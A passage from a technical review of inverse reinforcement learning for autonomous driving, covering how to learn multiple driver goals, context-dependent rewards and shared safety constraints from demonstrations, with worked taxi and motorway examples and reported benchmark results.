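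Perfect sorting did not produce accurate rewards. Mone and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards on a scale where a perfect match scores 0 and two unrelated rewards score about 0.71. In the three tasks that CoMI-IRL sorted perfectly, its better reward-learning method scored 0.34 for the pushing arm, 0.56 for the hopper and 0.37 for the cheetah. On the walker it scored 0.58, the same as k-means with 12 groups, which had sorted the recordings far less well. The measure ignores differences that come only from a potential, so they can't explain the distance from the true rewards. The policies trained on CoMI-IRL's clusters nevertheless performed significantly better than Ess-InfoGAIL's on all five robots.

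The demonstrations were also much tidier than data from real traffic. They came from trained policies with clearly different goals, and each goal had the same number of recordings. Mone and colleagues note that real data may contain subtler differences.

### When a cluster is not a goal

For the reaching arm, CoMI-IRL found 12 clusters with only six targets, because the arm can reach each target with its elbow bent either way and the algorithm gave each way its own cluster. Mone and colleagues count this as a success because an engineer can now choose how the arm bends. But the true reward depends only on how far the fingertip is from the target. Each separate reward penalised the other way of bending, so the rewards were on average 0.71 away from the true one, about as far as unrelated rewards would be. Taking the higher of the two rewards for each target reduced this to 0.54, but that requires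 knowing which two clusters share a target.

A similar method might assign different goals to drivers who change lanes early and drivers who change lanes late, even if both only want to make their exit. Fitting a mixture of rewards is less prone to this error, because it can group two quite different trips together if one reward explains both. But it can also find more rewards than there are goals. Alice had one goal, for the car to overtake exactly one of two lorries, but no single reward on the original states could express it. Two rewards can describe the trips she accepts, one for overtaking only the first lorry and one for overtaking only the second.

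An engineer could be misled by fitting a mixture to the trips of the taxi firm that meets its collision limit by driving Fast on half of them and Careful on the rest. The fit would produce one reward in which a collision counts for less than 5,000 minutes and another in which it counts for more. The engineer might wrongly conclude that the firm employs both hurried and cautious drivers. A new fleet using only the first reward would exceed the collision limit, and one using only the second would be slower than the limit requires.

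Clusters can also reflect circumstances, such as the destinations in Porto or the heavy traffic that may explain Sheng and colleagues' slowest group. Adding destination or traffic density to the model would help if the data include it.

Differences in skill are harder to remove. Suppose a new driver dislikes speed as much as other careful drivers but is bad at judging it, so she chooses 20 on only half of the stretches. The maximum-entropy model gives her a weight of −0.1 instead of −0.2, since it can't distinguish a weak preference from a strong one carried out badly. With enough drivers like her, the algorithm may find a third goal, and a car trained on it would copy their poor judgement as if it were a preference.

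### Rare goals and drivers in between

A goal that few drivers share is harder to find. If only 2 percent of the motorway drivers are fast, a driver who chooses 30 once has a 13 percent probability of being fast, compared with 88 percent when the groups are equal. After two such choices the probability is 53 percent, and after three it is 89 percent. These figures are correct if the learner already knows the fast drivers' reward. Usually it also has to find that reward from a small number of recordings, which it at first attributes mostly to careful drivers.

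When K is too small, recordings of the missing goals distort what the algorithm learns about the others. This happened when Mone and colleagues ran Ess-InfoGAIL with K set to three on the two arms, which had six goals. CoMI-IRL doesn't need K, but when it searches for densely linked groups, it discards as noise any group with less than 2 percent of the recordings or fewer than five recordings. If one taxi trip in a hundred carried a patient with a back injury and the driver avoided every bump, those trips could disappear from the results, even though they would matter a great deal to the passengers. In a test where a new goal was added after the first training, CoMI-IRL split the walker's new behaviour into a large cluster and a small one, and the small cluster made the results less consistent.

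LiMIIRL provides some evidence that separate goals can be recovered. When Snoswell and colleagues made some goals on their grid rarer than others, the method still learned accurate rewards and gave the rarer goals smaller shares. But goals on that grid are easy to infer from behaviour, since an agent that prefers water walks through water.

All these methods assume that drivers come in types, but their trade-offs between time and risk may vary continuously. Suppose the motorway drivers' weights on speed are spread evenly from −0.3 to +0.3, and the learner sees a long recording of each driver. A mixture of two goals then has fitted weights of about −0.14 and +0.14, and it predicts that everyone in the slower half chooses 20 on 57 percent of stretches. The most careful drivers actually choose it on 79 percent, while those who barely care about speed choose it on 33 percent. Drivers in the middle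 have almost the same preferences, but the learner puts some in the careful group and others in the fast one.

With long enough recordings, four types would fit better than three, and five better than four, so the number of types would depend on how much data the learner had. This does little harm if the types only summarise the traffic. It matters more if a firm offers its passengers a "careful" and a "fast" car and most of them want something in between. An older method avoids this problem by not using types. As Bighashdel and colleagues describe it, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf give every recording its own reward and assume that all the rewards come from one common distribution. The learner can then use what it knows about other drivers to estimate the weights of a driver it has seen only briefly.

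### Which of the rewards should the car use?

Even if a method recovers every goal perfectly, someone must decide which one a new car should follow. Koev (2026) makes this objection to all multi-intention IRL in *Social Impact Regularization in IQ-Learn*, a Delft master's thesis supervised by Mone and Cavalcante Siebert. He has the designer choose a style in advance and steers one learned reward towards it, instead of sorting the demonstrations.

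The designer writes two rewards by hand. One scores the car's own progress, speed and collisions, and the other scores its effect on nearby traffic, with points for giving way and penalties for forcing others to brake. An angle α sets the balance between them:

target = cos α × own reward + sin α × social reward

At 0° only the car's own reward counts, and at 90° only the social reward does. The learner uses the IQ-Learn method to fit the demonstrations, with a penalty whenever its reward differs from the target.

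Koev tested this at a simulated junction without traffic lights. The demonstrations came in equal parts from three trained drivers: an egoistic one (0°), a prosocial one (45°) and an altruistic one (90°). He trained one policy for each target angle and one with no target, all on the same mixed data. The table shows the percentage of trips with each outcome, averaged over five random seeds.

| Driver | Collided | Arrived | Ran out of time |
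|---|---|---|---|
| Egoistic demonstrator | 29 | 70 | 1 |
| Learned, egoistic target | 29 | 55 | 16 |
| Prosocial demonstrator | 25 | 54 | 21 |
| Learned, prosocial target | 23 | 46 | 32 |
| Altruistic demonstrator | 29 | 0 | 71 |
| Learned, altruistic target | 11 | 1 | 88 |
| Learned, no target | 18 | 24 | 58 |

The policy with no target reached its destination on only 24 percent of trips, compared with an average of 41 percent for the three demonstrators, and spent half its time stationary. The targets did produce clearly different styles from the same data. The prosocial policy had fewer collisions than the prosocial demonstrator, which Koev emphasises, but the difference of two percentage points is no larger than the variation between seeds.

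The steering was less accurate at the altruistic end. Koev measured each policy's balance between the two rewards as an angle, and got 0°, 30° and 131° for targets of 0°, 45° and 90°. The altruistic policy avoided many collisions by hardly ever crossing the junction.

Koev's method gives the designer a choice, but it brings back the hand-written rewards that IRL was meant to replace. She must also decide how strongly to enforce the target and define where on the road the car's actions affect its neighbours. Koev acknowledges this burden and says the designer may not know the right angle for a given task.

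His demonstrators also show why accurate sorting would not be enough. A perfect multi-intention method would find three rewards in his data, each with a share of one third. All three drivers collided on at least a quarter of their trips, so the designer might not want any of those rewards. The shares would not help her choose because they measure only how common a style is. In Porto, 85 to 90 percent of the drivers may prefer fast roads, but a passenger who gets carsick on the motorway still wants the other route.

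## What if the same driver wants different things in different situations?

The passenger who gets carsick on the motorway may still want it on a day when she is late for a flight. Fixed weights on comfort and time describe her on only one of those days. The simplest remedy is to make the circumstances, or *context*, an input to the reward. Suppose a driver on the three-speed motorway has a weight of −0.2 on speed in rain and +0.2 when it is dry. One formula covers both:

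reward = (0.2 − 0.4 × rain) × speed

Here rain is 1 when it is raining and 0 otherwise. The same formula ranks 20 metres per second highest in rain and 30 highest on a dry road.

Knox and colleagues apply the same idea to the people a car has to serve. Whose interests count, and how much, varies between vehicles, and can change even for one car when it enters a region with different driving habits. A designer might therefore need many reward functions. But if the car could observe which people it has to serve, a single reward function could cover all these cases. The car could then learn one policy for many contexts, and perhaps for new ones.

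Any collection of rewards can be combined into one this way, provided the car knows which one applies. But context does not help with a goal that no reward can express within a single context. For example, the taxi firm's limit of one collision per 1,000 trips is equally hard to express as a reward in rain and in sunshine.

The car also has to observe the context, and the recordings have to include different contexts. Suppose they show that the driver's weight on speed is 0 on a dry day when she isn't in a hurry, +0.2 on a dry day when she is, and −0.2 in rain when she isn't, but they never show her hurrying in rain. If the effects of rain and hurry add up, the missing weight is 0 and she chooses 20 a third of the time. If she ignores her hurry whenever it rains, the weight is −0.2 and she chooses 20 two thirds of the time. Both rules fit every recording. Ten yes-or-no circumstances have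 1,024 combinations, so most collections of recordings will miss many of them.

Recordings also don't show how good one context is compared with another. Under the formula above, a dry stretch at 30 earns 6 points and a wet stretch at 20 earns −4, so a car choosing between two equally long routes would take the dry one. But the driver never made that choice, and adding 10 points to every wet stretch would explain her speeds equally well.

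### Two kinds of driver, or two kinds of weather?

Suppose it rains half the time, and every driver has the weather-dependent reward above. If nobody records the weather, the pooled speeds are the same as in the earlier example, where half the drivers were careful and half were fast. The sequence of speeds within a trip doesn't distinguish the two cases either, as long as the weather stays the same throughout the trip. A mixture model would find two goals, each with a share of one half, but would wrongly attribute them to two different groups of drivers.

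Other comparisons do tell the two explanations apart. The table shows how often each event happens, assuming both kinds of driver are equally common in all weather.

| Event | Careful and fast drivers | One kind of driver, wet and dry days |
|---|---|---|
| A driver chooses 20 | 37.8% | 37.8% |
| A driver chooses 20 three times on one trip | 14.8% | 14.8% |
| The same driver chooses 20 on two days with unrelated weather | 22.5% | 14.3% |
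| Two drivers on the same road at the same time both choose 20 | 14.3% | 22.5% |
| A driver chooses 20 in rain | 37.8% | 66.5% |

Comparing one driver's trips on different days shows that driver's lasting preferences, and comparing trips that different drivers made at the same time shows the effect of conditions they shared, such as rain. Neither comparison requires a record of the weather. But the days have to be far enough apart, because someone who drives twice in the same wet week will look like a careful person even if they are only being careful because of the rain.

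Recording the weather is the more direct method, but it can mislead on its own. Suppose there are two kinds of drivers and neither reacts to rain, but many fast drivers stay at home when it is wet, so careful drivers make up 80 percent of traffic in rain and 20 percent when it is dry. Drivers then choose 20 on 55 percent of stretches in rain and 21 percent in dry weather, as if rain strongly affected their choices. Only recordings of the same people in both conditions would show that it doesn't. The Los Angeles data that Huang and colleagues used are not enough to test this, because they cover one stretch of motorway on one morning.

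### When rain changes the road and not the goal

A driver who slows down in rain may want the same thing as always. Suppose that on the airport trip she counts one extra collision per 1,000 trips as 4 minutes. On a dry day, Fast totals 20 + 8 = 28 minutes, less than the 30 for Careful. If rain doubles the collision rates, Fast totals 20 + 16 = 36, Moderate totals 26 + 8 = 34, and Careful still totals 30. She switches from Fast to Careful even though she weighs time against collisions the same way as before.

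An engineer whose model used dry-weather collision rates for rain too would conclude that the driver considers a collision less bad than a 5-minute delay when it is dry and worse than one in rain. The inferred reward would match her choices well until she bought tyres that gripped as well on wet roads as on dry ones. She would then drive Fast in rain, but a car with that reward would not.

*A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) gives a minimal example of this kind of error. A hidden context determines where each action leads. The learner averages over the contexts and treats the states an expert visits most as the most rewarding, so it ranks two states in the wrong order whenever the expert reaches the better one less than half the time. A learner that first estimates the expert's context can recover the right order.

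### Learning how context sets the weights

When the recordings do include the context, the learner's task is to find the rule that turns it into reward weights. Belogolovsky, Korsunsky and colleagues (2019), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Contextual MDPs*, describe a context by a list of shares that add up to 1, one for each of several basic situations. A table W holds a row of reward weights for each basic situation, and the weights for a context c are the average of the rows in those proportions:

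weights(c) = cᵀW

If the row for a hurried trip has +0.2 on speed and the row for a careful trip has −0.2, a trip that is three quarters hurried and one quarter careful gets +0.1.

The algorithm starts from a guess at the table W. For each context, it computes the best driving under the guessed weights and measures how many more points this scores than the demonstrator's driving. If this margin is zero in every context, the demonstrator's driving is already the best possible under the guess. Otherwise, the algorithm changes the table in the direction that shrinks the margin. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove that the average margin is a convex function of the table, so this search, unlike EM, cannot get stuck at a poor solution that no small change improves. A table of zeros would also have a margin of zero, but one version of the algorithm avoids it by rescaling the table to a fixed size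 after each step. One demonstration per context is enough if there are many contexts.

The method was tested on a simulated three-lane highway where one slower car was always in view. The features were the learner's speed, whether it was on the road, and whether it had hit the other car. The context set the priorities among these features. For example, an ambulance should go fast and may leave the road, while a bus should avoid collisions and stay on the road. In contexts absent from the training data, all the algorithms compared eventually earned as much reward as the expert.

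This is good evidence that a learner can handle contexts between those it has seen. It is weaker evidence about people, because the expert was a program that drove optimally under a known rule, and the learner received the context as exact numbers, which nobody has for a passenger's hurry.

Belogolovsky and colleagues also tested their method on real human decisions in another field, the treatment of sepsis, using hospital records of 14,591 patients. The context was seven facts about each patient, such as age, weight and whether the patient was on a ventilator at the start. The learner had to predict which of five dose levels of a blood-pressure drug the doctors chose. With the linear rule, it matched the doctors' choice 45 percent of the time. With a neural network instead, it matched 84 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a network that copied the doctors' actions directly.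 The convexity proof covers only the linear rule, which matched the doctors least often.

They conclude that doctors adapt treatment to the patient. The results are consistent with that, but they did not compare the method with a version that leaves out the context. Two earlier methods reached 79 and 80 percent on similar data.

Learning a reward for each context has an advantage over copying behaviour, because the best behaviour can change suddenly when the context changes a little. If the charge for a collision on the airport trip rises from 4.9 to 5.1, the best choice switches from Fast to Careful. A learner that copies actions has to locate that switch exactly, whereas one that learns the reward can get the charge slightly wrong and lose little, since at 5.1 Fast is only 0.2 worse than Careful. Belogolovsky and colleagues prove more generally that the loss from using a policy made for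 a nearby context is at most proportional to the distance between the contexts. The guarantee covers only mixtures of the basic situations in the table, so a table with rows for dry roads and rain would not cover snow.

Belogolovsky and colleagues' method also saves computation compared with adding the context to the state and running ordinary IRL. On a grid with 12 squares, their method's running time stayed the same as the number of contexts grew, while the running time of ordinary IRL increased.

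### Weights that change during a drive

A passenger may be in a hurry for the whole trip, but the road can change from a straight to a sharp bend in seconds. In *Driving Style Encoder* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), a neural network continually resets the reward weights as the car drives. The planner, from Volkswagen, generates many candidate paths in each planning cycle. The network takes in 15 features and 8 steering and acceleration values for every candidate and predicts the 15 reward weights for the next cycle. The planner averages the weights over recent cycles so that the car's driving style doesn't change abruptly. The network infers the situation from the candidates, so nobody has to label it.

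Rosbach and colleagues trained and tested the network on recordings of three drives through the centre of Hamburg. They compared it with a mixture that clusters the recordings and learns a reward for each cluster, and with a separate set of linear weights for each of four situations identified by hand. The table shows how close the network's planned paths came to the human driver's, relative to each alternative.

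| Situation | Compared with clustered rewards | Compared with weights fitted to that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Sharp turns | 21% closer | About the same |
| Stopping, starting and turning | 21% closer | About the same |
| Stopping and starting | About the same | 13% closer |
| Following a lane | Further away | Further away |

The network did roughly as well as weights tuned by someone who knew the situation in advance, except on the easiest task, where its weights varied from cycle to cycle and a constant set would have done better. Rosbach and colleagues report that, in training, a single set of weights for every situation reduced the distance from human driving by 60 percent, while the network reduced it by 78 percent. The two started from different distances, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much worse a fixed reward does.

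Better predictions from changing weights do not prove that drivers' wishes change. For example, drivers keep to the centre of the lane on straight roads and stray from it in bends, but fixed penalties for leaving the centre and for sideways acceleration would produce some of that. Changing weights may also be compensating for features that the designers left out. They also make the reward harder to audit, because an engineer has to work out separately for each situation how many kilometres of progress would offset a collision.

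The clustered alternative has a weakness when no human is driving, because the planner then infers which cluster applies from its own previous plan rather than from a human's path, as it does in training. If the car has just planned as if it were following a lane, that plan is treated as evidence that it should keep doing so.

A driver's priorities can change during a trip. In *Multi-Objective Planning with Contextual Lexicographic Reward Preferences* (2025), each state belongs to a context, and each context has its own ranking of the objectives. A car could put pedestrians' comfort above speed beside a school and reverse the order on a motorway. The method infers each state's context from a few expert demonstrations, but the designer must already know the objectives and the possible rankings. It also uses the rewards observed at each step, which recordings of human driving do not contain.

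Sometimes the context is the next manoeuvre. Lee, Isele and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal Costmap Inference for MPC via Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned from 215 recorded lane changes on a Californian motorway. If the lanes on both sides are free, some drivers go left and others go right, so a reward fitted to all of them does not determine which way the car should go. Lee and colleagues therefore gave their network the target lane as an input. The network predicts the cost of each position on the road at every tenth of a second over the next three seconds.

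In 50 simulated runs in dense traffic, the two versions of the new planner completed the lane change 74 and 82 percent of the time. An older method without the target lane never completed it, although it succeeded in 32 percent of runs when the researchers added a speed target by hand. The new method also added the timing and a rule that penalizes unvisited positions, so the improvement can't be attributed to the target lane alone. Even with the correct target lane as input, the two versions collided in 10 and 18 percent of runs. Adding a separate collision checker left the first version's rate at 10 percent and cut the second's to 4 percent.

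### Inferring the goal from one demonstration

If nothing records the context, the car might infer it from a sample of the driving its passenger wants. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2019) trains two networks on unlabelled demonstrations of many related tasks. The first summarises a demonstration's goal as a few numbers, and the second is a reward function that takes those numbers as an extra input. The second network could learn a reward that doesn't depend on the numbers, so training also favours reward functions that produce behaviour from which the first network can recover them. For a new task, the first network can infer the numbers from one demonstration.

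In one of their tests, a point in a maze had to get around a barrier to reach a target the learner had not seen in training. After one demonstration, the researchers either left the barrier where it was or moved it to the other side. The scores measure distance from the target, so values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Same barrier | Barrier moved |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | −5.2 | −5.4 |
| Reward with inferred goal | −7.4 | −9.0 |
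| Imitation with inferred goal | −6.7 | −28.6 |
| One reward for all the tasks | −18.2 | −29.1 |

When the barrier stayed in place, copying behaviour worked slightly better than learning a reward. When the barrier was moved, the policy that copied behaviour kept heading for the old gap. The learned reward still favoured reaching the target, and a new policy trained on it found another way round. Yu and colleagues say that the method with one reward for all tasks learned an "average" reward. The pooled motorway learner failed in the same way when it inferred that nobody cares about speed.

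In Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalize and Guide*, the learner gets between 2 and 25 demonstrations of the new task and hundreds of related ones, but can practise only on the new task. Its reward has two parts:

reward = d(s, a) + λ[p(s) − p(s′)]

The first part, d, estimates whether action a in state s looks like something an expert at this task would do. The second part rewards the learner for getting closer to states an expert would visit, using p, an estimate of how many steps away the nearest such state is. If p stayed fixed, these rewards would work much like the potentials that leave the best policy unchanged. They help a learner that has strayed from those states return to them.

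On nine simulated tasks, such as stacking blocks and opening doors, this method succeeded 81 percent of the time on average. Yu and colleagues' method, which was not designed for learning a single task, succeeded 11 percent of the time. Liu and Zhang attribute that low rate to the amount of practice it needs across many tasks within a fixed budget. However, Liu and Zhang's own reward develops together with the policy, and nobody can reuse it to train a new policy from scratch. An engineer could not carry it over to next year's car as a statement of the driver's goal.

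Neither study involved driving, and the tasks in both differ mainly in what the robot has to reach or move. A single demonstration shows the target because it ends with the robot reaching or moving it. A trade-off between time and risk is much harder to see. If the road is empty, someone in a hurry and someone with all day may drive identically, so a single drive would not show which of them is in the car.

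### Letting the passenger choose

The car can also let the passenger choose from a menu of driving profiles, which makes the passenger's wishes an observed context. Some production cars have such a menu. Tesla's driver-assistance software offers speed profiles such as Chill and Hurry. In October 2025 Tesla added a faster one called Mad Max, and the US road-safety regulator asked the company for information.

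A profile name doesn't fully specify what a passenger wants. Two passengers who both pick Hurry may be willing to give up different amounts of comfort to save a minute, and the manufacturer chooses the actual weights. It must also decide how Hurry should work in rain, even if no one has ever demonstrated hurried driving in those conditions.

It is harder to decide which parts of the goal the passenger should control. Knox and colleagues count pedestrians, cyclists, people in other cars, nearby residents and regulators among the stakeholders, but none of them choose from the menu. A passenger can reasonably accept firmer braking, a bumpier road or a later arrival, since she bears most of the consequences herself, but she cannot accept a collision on behalf of a cyclist. Some contexts should not be on a menu either. Belogolovsky and colleagues' ambulance may leave the road because of the job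 it is doing, and someone other than its driver ought to confirm that it is doing that job.

However, it is hard to save time without adding risk. On the airport trip, switching from Careful to Fast saves ten minutes but adds two collisions per 1,000 trips. If a Hurry button selects Fast, a passenger who presses it also decides how much risk other people face, even though the button appears to be about punctuality. If the firm applied its limit of one collision per 1,000 trips to each profile, Hurry could select Moderate, which saves four minutes.

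If the limit applied to the fleet as a whole, Hurry could mean Fast only while at least half the passengers chose Careful. If 60 percent pick Hurry, the fleet averages 1.2 collisions per 1,000 trips, which exceeds the limit even though every passenger made a choice the menu allowed.

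## Should avoiding collisions be learned as a constraint instead of a reward?

Passengers disagree about speed, but almost all of them want to avoid collisions. An engineer could therefore use recordings of many drivers to learn what they all avoid, and treat it as a constraint, a limit the car must not break however much reward it would gain. She could then learn a separate reward for each driver's preferences about speed, comfort and route. She would need to learn the constraint only once, and wouldn't have to guess how large a collision penalty should be. A constraint can also express a limit like the taxi firm's, which no weighted sum can.

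### Forbidding what the demonstrators avoid

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* infers limits from demonstrations, much as IRL infers rewards. Most versions assume that the engineer already knows the reward. The learner then repeats three steps:

1. Find the best policy for the reward under the constraints found so far. At the start there are none.
2. Compare this policy with the demonstrations, and look for something that it does and the demonstrators avoid.
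3. Forbid that behaviour and return to step 1, or stop if the policy already matches the demonstrations.

Suppose a car on a motorway is rewarded for saving time. The first policy drives at 50 metres per second (112 miles an hour). No demonstrator exceeds 40, so the learner forbids anything faster. The second policy drives at 40, but only 5 metres behind the car in front. The demonstrators always leave at least 20 metres, so the learner forbids smaller gaps. The third policy drives much as the demonstrators do, so the search ends.

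On a small map, the learner can keep a list of forbidden places. On a real road, it usually trains a neural network to estimate the probability that each action is allowed in each state. Training raises the estimate for actions the demonstrators took and lowers it for actions the learner's own policy took. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that some safe actions fall in both groups, so training both raises and lowers their estimates and may end up marking them unsafe.

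They also explain how a learned ban differs from a learned penalty. In a version of their example, one route is worth 10 points and another is worth 9, yet the demonstrators always take the second. The first route may cross a place that is forbidden, or one that carries a 2-point penalty. Roadworks then reduce the second route to 7 points. A car that learned the ban still takes the second route, but a car that learned the penalty switches to the first, which is worth 8 after the penalty. Recordings from before the roadworks cannot show which car does what the demonstrators would want.

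### Speed and distance limits on German motorways

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) introduces a driving test for methods that infer constraints. The test uses drone recordings of German motorways, divided into 3,041 scenarios. In each, the learner controls one car and has to reach a destination without colliding, leaving the road or running out of time. One version of the task limits speed to 40 metres per second (89 miles an hour), and another requires a gap of at least 20 metres to other cars.

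Nobody knows which limits the recorded drivers were observing, so Liu and colleagues could not use their trips as demonstrations. Instead, they trained an agent that was given the limits and kept only the trips on which it stayed within them. The learners received these trips and the reward, but not the limits. The table counts only the reward a car collected without breaking the limit.

| Method | Trips over the speed limit | Reward, speed task | Trips with too small a gap | Reward, distance task |
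|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalties added to the reward | 14% | −19.3 | 19% | −17.0 |
| Classifier of allowed and forbidden actions | 33% | −0.3 | 33% | 3.8 |
| Maximum entropy, one estimated constraint | 31% | 1.0 | 41% | 2.2 |
| Maximum entropy, a range of possible constraints | 24% | −0.9 | 31% | 4.6 |

Every method broke the limit on at least one trip in seven. The method that used penalties broke it least but left the road much more often than the others. The last method, which Liu and colleagues proposed, requires the policy to satisfy many constraints that would each explain the data. This made the policy more cautious than using a single best estimate of the constraint did.

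None of the methods reliably prevented collisions, and Liu and colleagues found this problem especially pronounced in the distance task. The limits may be partly to blame, because a car can stay within such a limit and still have no time to react. At 30 metres per second, roughly the average in the recordings, a car covers a 20-metre gap in two thirds of a second, while drivers are usually advised to leave two seconds.

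The benchmark also doesn't test whether a method can identify the limits that careful and fast drivers share, which is what makes the proposal attractive. Within each task, all the demonstrations come from agents trained on the same known reward, so the drivers don't differ in this way.

### Whose restraint is informative?

Suppose we add a fourth speed, 35 metres per second, to the three-speed motorway, and nobody in the recordings uses it. It may be forbidden, or the drivers may not want it. If it were allowed, a careful driver, with a weight of −0.2 on speed, would choose it on only 3 percent of stretches, so three stretches in a row without it are only 1.1 times as probable with a ban as without one. A fast driver, with a weight of +0.2, would choose it on 64 percent of stretches, so three in a row without it are 22 times as probable with a ban as without one.

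Limits show most clearly in the behaviour of people who would gain by breaking them. Drivers with different goals are tempted to break different limits, which is one reason to include varied drivers in the data. But ordinary drivers gain nothing by colliding, so their driving doesn't show whether they treat avoiding collisions as a constraint or just dislike collisions very much. Recordings can still show the smallest gap or highest speed that a hurried driver will accept.

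Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) build on the same idea in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*. For example, a household robot should not break plates, whether it is making toast or washing up. Their method assumes that each task has a known reward and that all tasks share one constraint. It trains a policy for each task, then looks for the constraint that these policies together violate most compared with the demonstrators. It then retrains each policy to satisfy that constraint and repeats the process.

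The method was tested on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze with ten possible goals. The robot could walk through the walls but was penalized for it, so the learner had to infer from the demonstrations where the walls were. With demonstrations for only one goal, the learner inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. Learning a separate map for each goal and combining the ten maps also failed. Fitting one constraint to all ten sets of demonstrations at once recovered most of the maze, because the routes to different goals passed through different parts of it.

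Constraints learned from one task can be too strict or too loose for another. *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees* (Baert, Leroux and Simoens, 2023) tested this by moving constraints between two simulated robot tasks, driving to a goal and pushing a box to a goal, both among hazards. The constraints learned from pushing were so strict that the reward for driving fell from 13.9 to 0.5. With the constraints learned from driving, the pushing robot's hazard cost was about twice as high, at 55 instead of 26. Moving constraints to a different robot doing the same task did less harm.

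Kim and colleagues prove that a learner can identify the true constraint exactly, but only with as many distinct demonstrators as state-action pairs, and only if the constraint limits what each demonstrator does. A weaker but more useful result is that, if new tasks come from the same distribution as the old ones, a learner trained on enough tasks will on average perform about as well and as safely as the demonstrators. On an unusual trip, a learned driver may still be much less safe than that average.

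### Why mixtures of safe driving are safe

A taxi firm seldom knows the reward behind each driver's behaviour. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, learn constraints without knowing the demonstrators' rewards. They assume only that all demonstrators are safe and that each constraint limits the average total of a weighted sum of measured features.

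Call the cost weights c and the limit L. A policy with feature expectations μ is safe if c·μ is at most L. Suppose policies A and B are both safe, and a car uses A with probability p and B otherwise. Its average cost is

p(c·μ_A) + (1 − p)(c·μ_B) ≤ pL + (1 − p)L = L

so the mixture is safe too. The argument works for any c and L, so the engineer needs to know neither. She also does not need to know what the drivers wanted, or whether they drove well by their own standards. The same reasoning covers any number of demonstrators and limits.

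If the features on the airport trip are collisions and minutes, and Careful and Fast are both known to be safe, then their even mixture, with 1 collision per 1,000 trips and 25 minutes, is certified as safe. Moderate, with 1 collision and 26 minutes, is not certified, because it lies off the line between them. It could be unsafe even though it has fewer collisions than Fast and takes less time than Careful. For example, the true limit might be that minutes + 5 × collisions must not exceed 30. Careful, Fast and every mixture of them score exactly 30, while Moderate scores 31. Lindner and colleagues prove that for any policy outside the mixtures, some set of limits fits all the demonstrations and makes that policy unsafe.

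An engineer who knows that safety depends only on collisions can rule out such a limit by leaving minutes out of the features. Moderate's 1 collision then lies between Careful's 0 and Fast's 2, so by the argument Moderate is safe. The drivers' rewards can still depend on minutes. Choosing the features well can help her more than many extra recordings.

The engineer also has to be careful about what counts as one demonstrator. A driver who goes Fast on half her trips and Careful on the rest is safe under the firm's limit. But if the engineer sorted those trips by style and treated each style as a safe demonstration, she would certify driving Fast on every trip as safe, even though it breaks the limit.

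Lindner and colleagues tried the method, called CoCoRL, in a simulated four-way junction. Their demonstrators were synthetic drivers, each optimised for a different reward under the same limits. In one test, the demonstrators only turned left or right, and the learner was then rewarded for going straight on. With about 200 demonstrations, it drove safely and earned a high reward. In another test, it learned the limits among defensive drivers and still respected them among aggressive ones, while a baseline that reused the demonstrators' policies became unsafe. When the optimiser found no policy within the certified set, the car stopped before the junction, which was safe but earned no reward.

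Kim and colleagues object that a learner confined to mixtures of past behaviour cannot generalise and may do very badly on a new task. The test of going straight on answers part of this objection. The certificate applies to averages of features, so a manoeuvre that nobody demonstrated can qualify if its averages match those of some mixture. How many new manoeuvres qualify depends on how varied the demonstrators are. Lindner and colleagues prove that if the demonstrators are optimal for varied enough goals, the loss from staying within the certified set eventually falls to zero, because every corner of the true safe region that matters for such goals is the best choice for some of those goals. For example, a driver who takes Moderate to catch a flight would add a third corner to the airport trip and turn the certified line into a triangle.

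### Finding the limits and the goals together

CoCoRL finds limits without finding out what each driver wants. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* presents a method, MOCI, that estimates both from unlabelled recordings. It takes the mixture model of multi-intention IRL and adds a set C of forbidden places, shared by everyone. For a recording ζ with feature totals f(ζ), the probability is

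P(ζ) = ρ₁ exp(w₁·f(ζ)) / Z(C, w₁) + … + ρₖ exp(wₖ·f(ζ)) / Z(C, wₖ)

if ζ stays out of C, and zero otherwise. As before, ρ is a goal's share and w its reward weights. Z now adds up only the trajectories that stay out of C.

Forbidding a place removes every trajectory through it from Z. This makes all the recordings more probable if none of them passes through that place, but any recording that does becomes impossible. MOCI therefore considers forbidding only places that no demonstrator visited. It fits the shares and weights by expectation-maximisation, and in each round it also adds forbidden places one at a time, choosing the one that raises the likelihood most. It stops adding places when the gain from the best remaining candidate falls below a threshold.

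The researchers tested MOCI on small grids of grass, rock, water and plain ground. One kind of expert preferred to walk on grass and the other on rock. Both walked from one corner to the opposite one, and neither could enter the water. MOCI recovered both preferences and the constraint against entering water from 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten from each kind of expert. On a grid of 36 cells, it also classified several harmless cells as forbidden when no expert had visited them.

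The mean squared error of its constraint map was 0.027 on grids of 25 cells, compared with 0.25 and 0.36 for two older methods that assume a single kind of demonstrator. If each cell is either allowed or forbidden, an error of 0.027 means less than one wrong cell per grid, and 0.25 means about six.

Another comparison by the researchers suggests that sorting the experts was not the main reason for this. Over 50 random sets of demonstrations, the error was 0.0267 when they fitted a single preference to everyone and 0.0233 when they fitted two. The simpler model found 93.5 percent of the forbidden cells and the full model 95.5 percent. The second preference made each recording only about 3 percent more probable. The list of unvisited cells is the same however the experts are sorted, so a learner can find most of the forbidden cells without knowing each expert's preference. If this held on real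 roads, an engineer could learn shared prohibitions without first sorting drivers by goal, which is a harder problem.

The diversity of the experts still matters, even when the learner ignores it, because experts with different preferences together visit more of the safe region. Experts who prefer grass don't visit the rocks, so a learner that saw only their demonstrations could mistakenly forbid more harmless cells. The same applies to experts who prefer rocks and don't visit the grass.

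### Unvisited places are not necessarily forbidden

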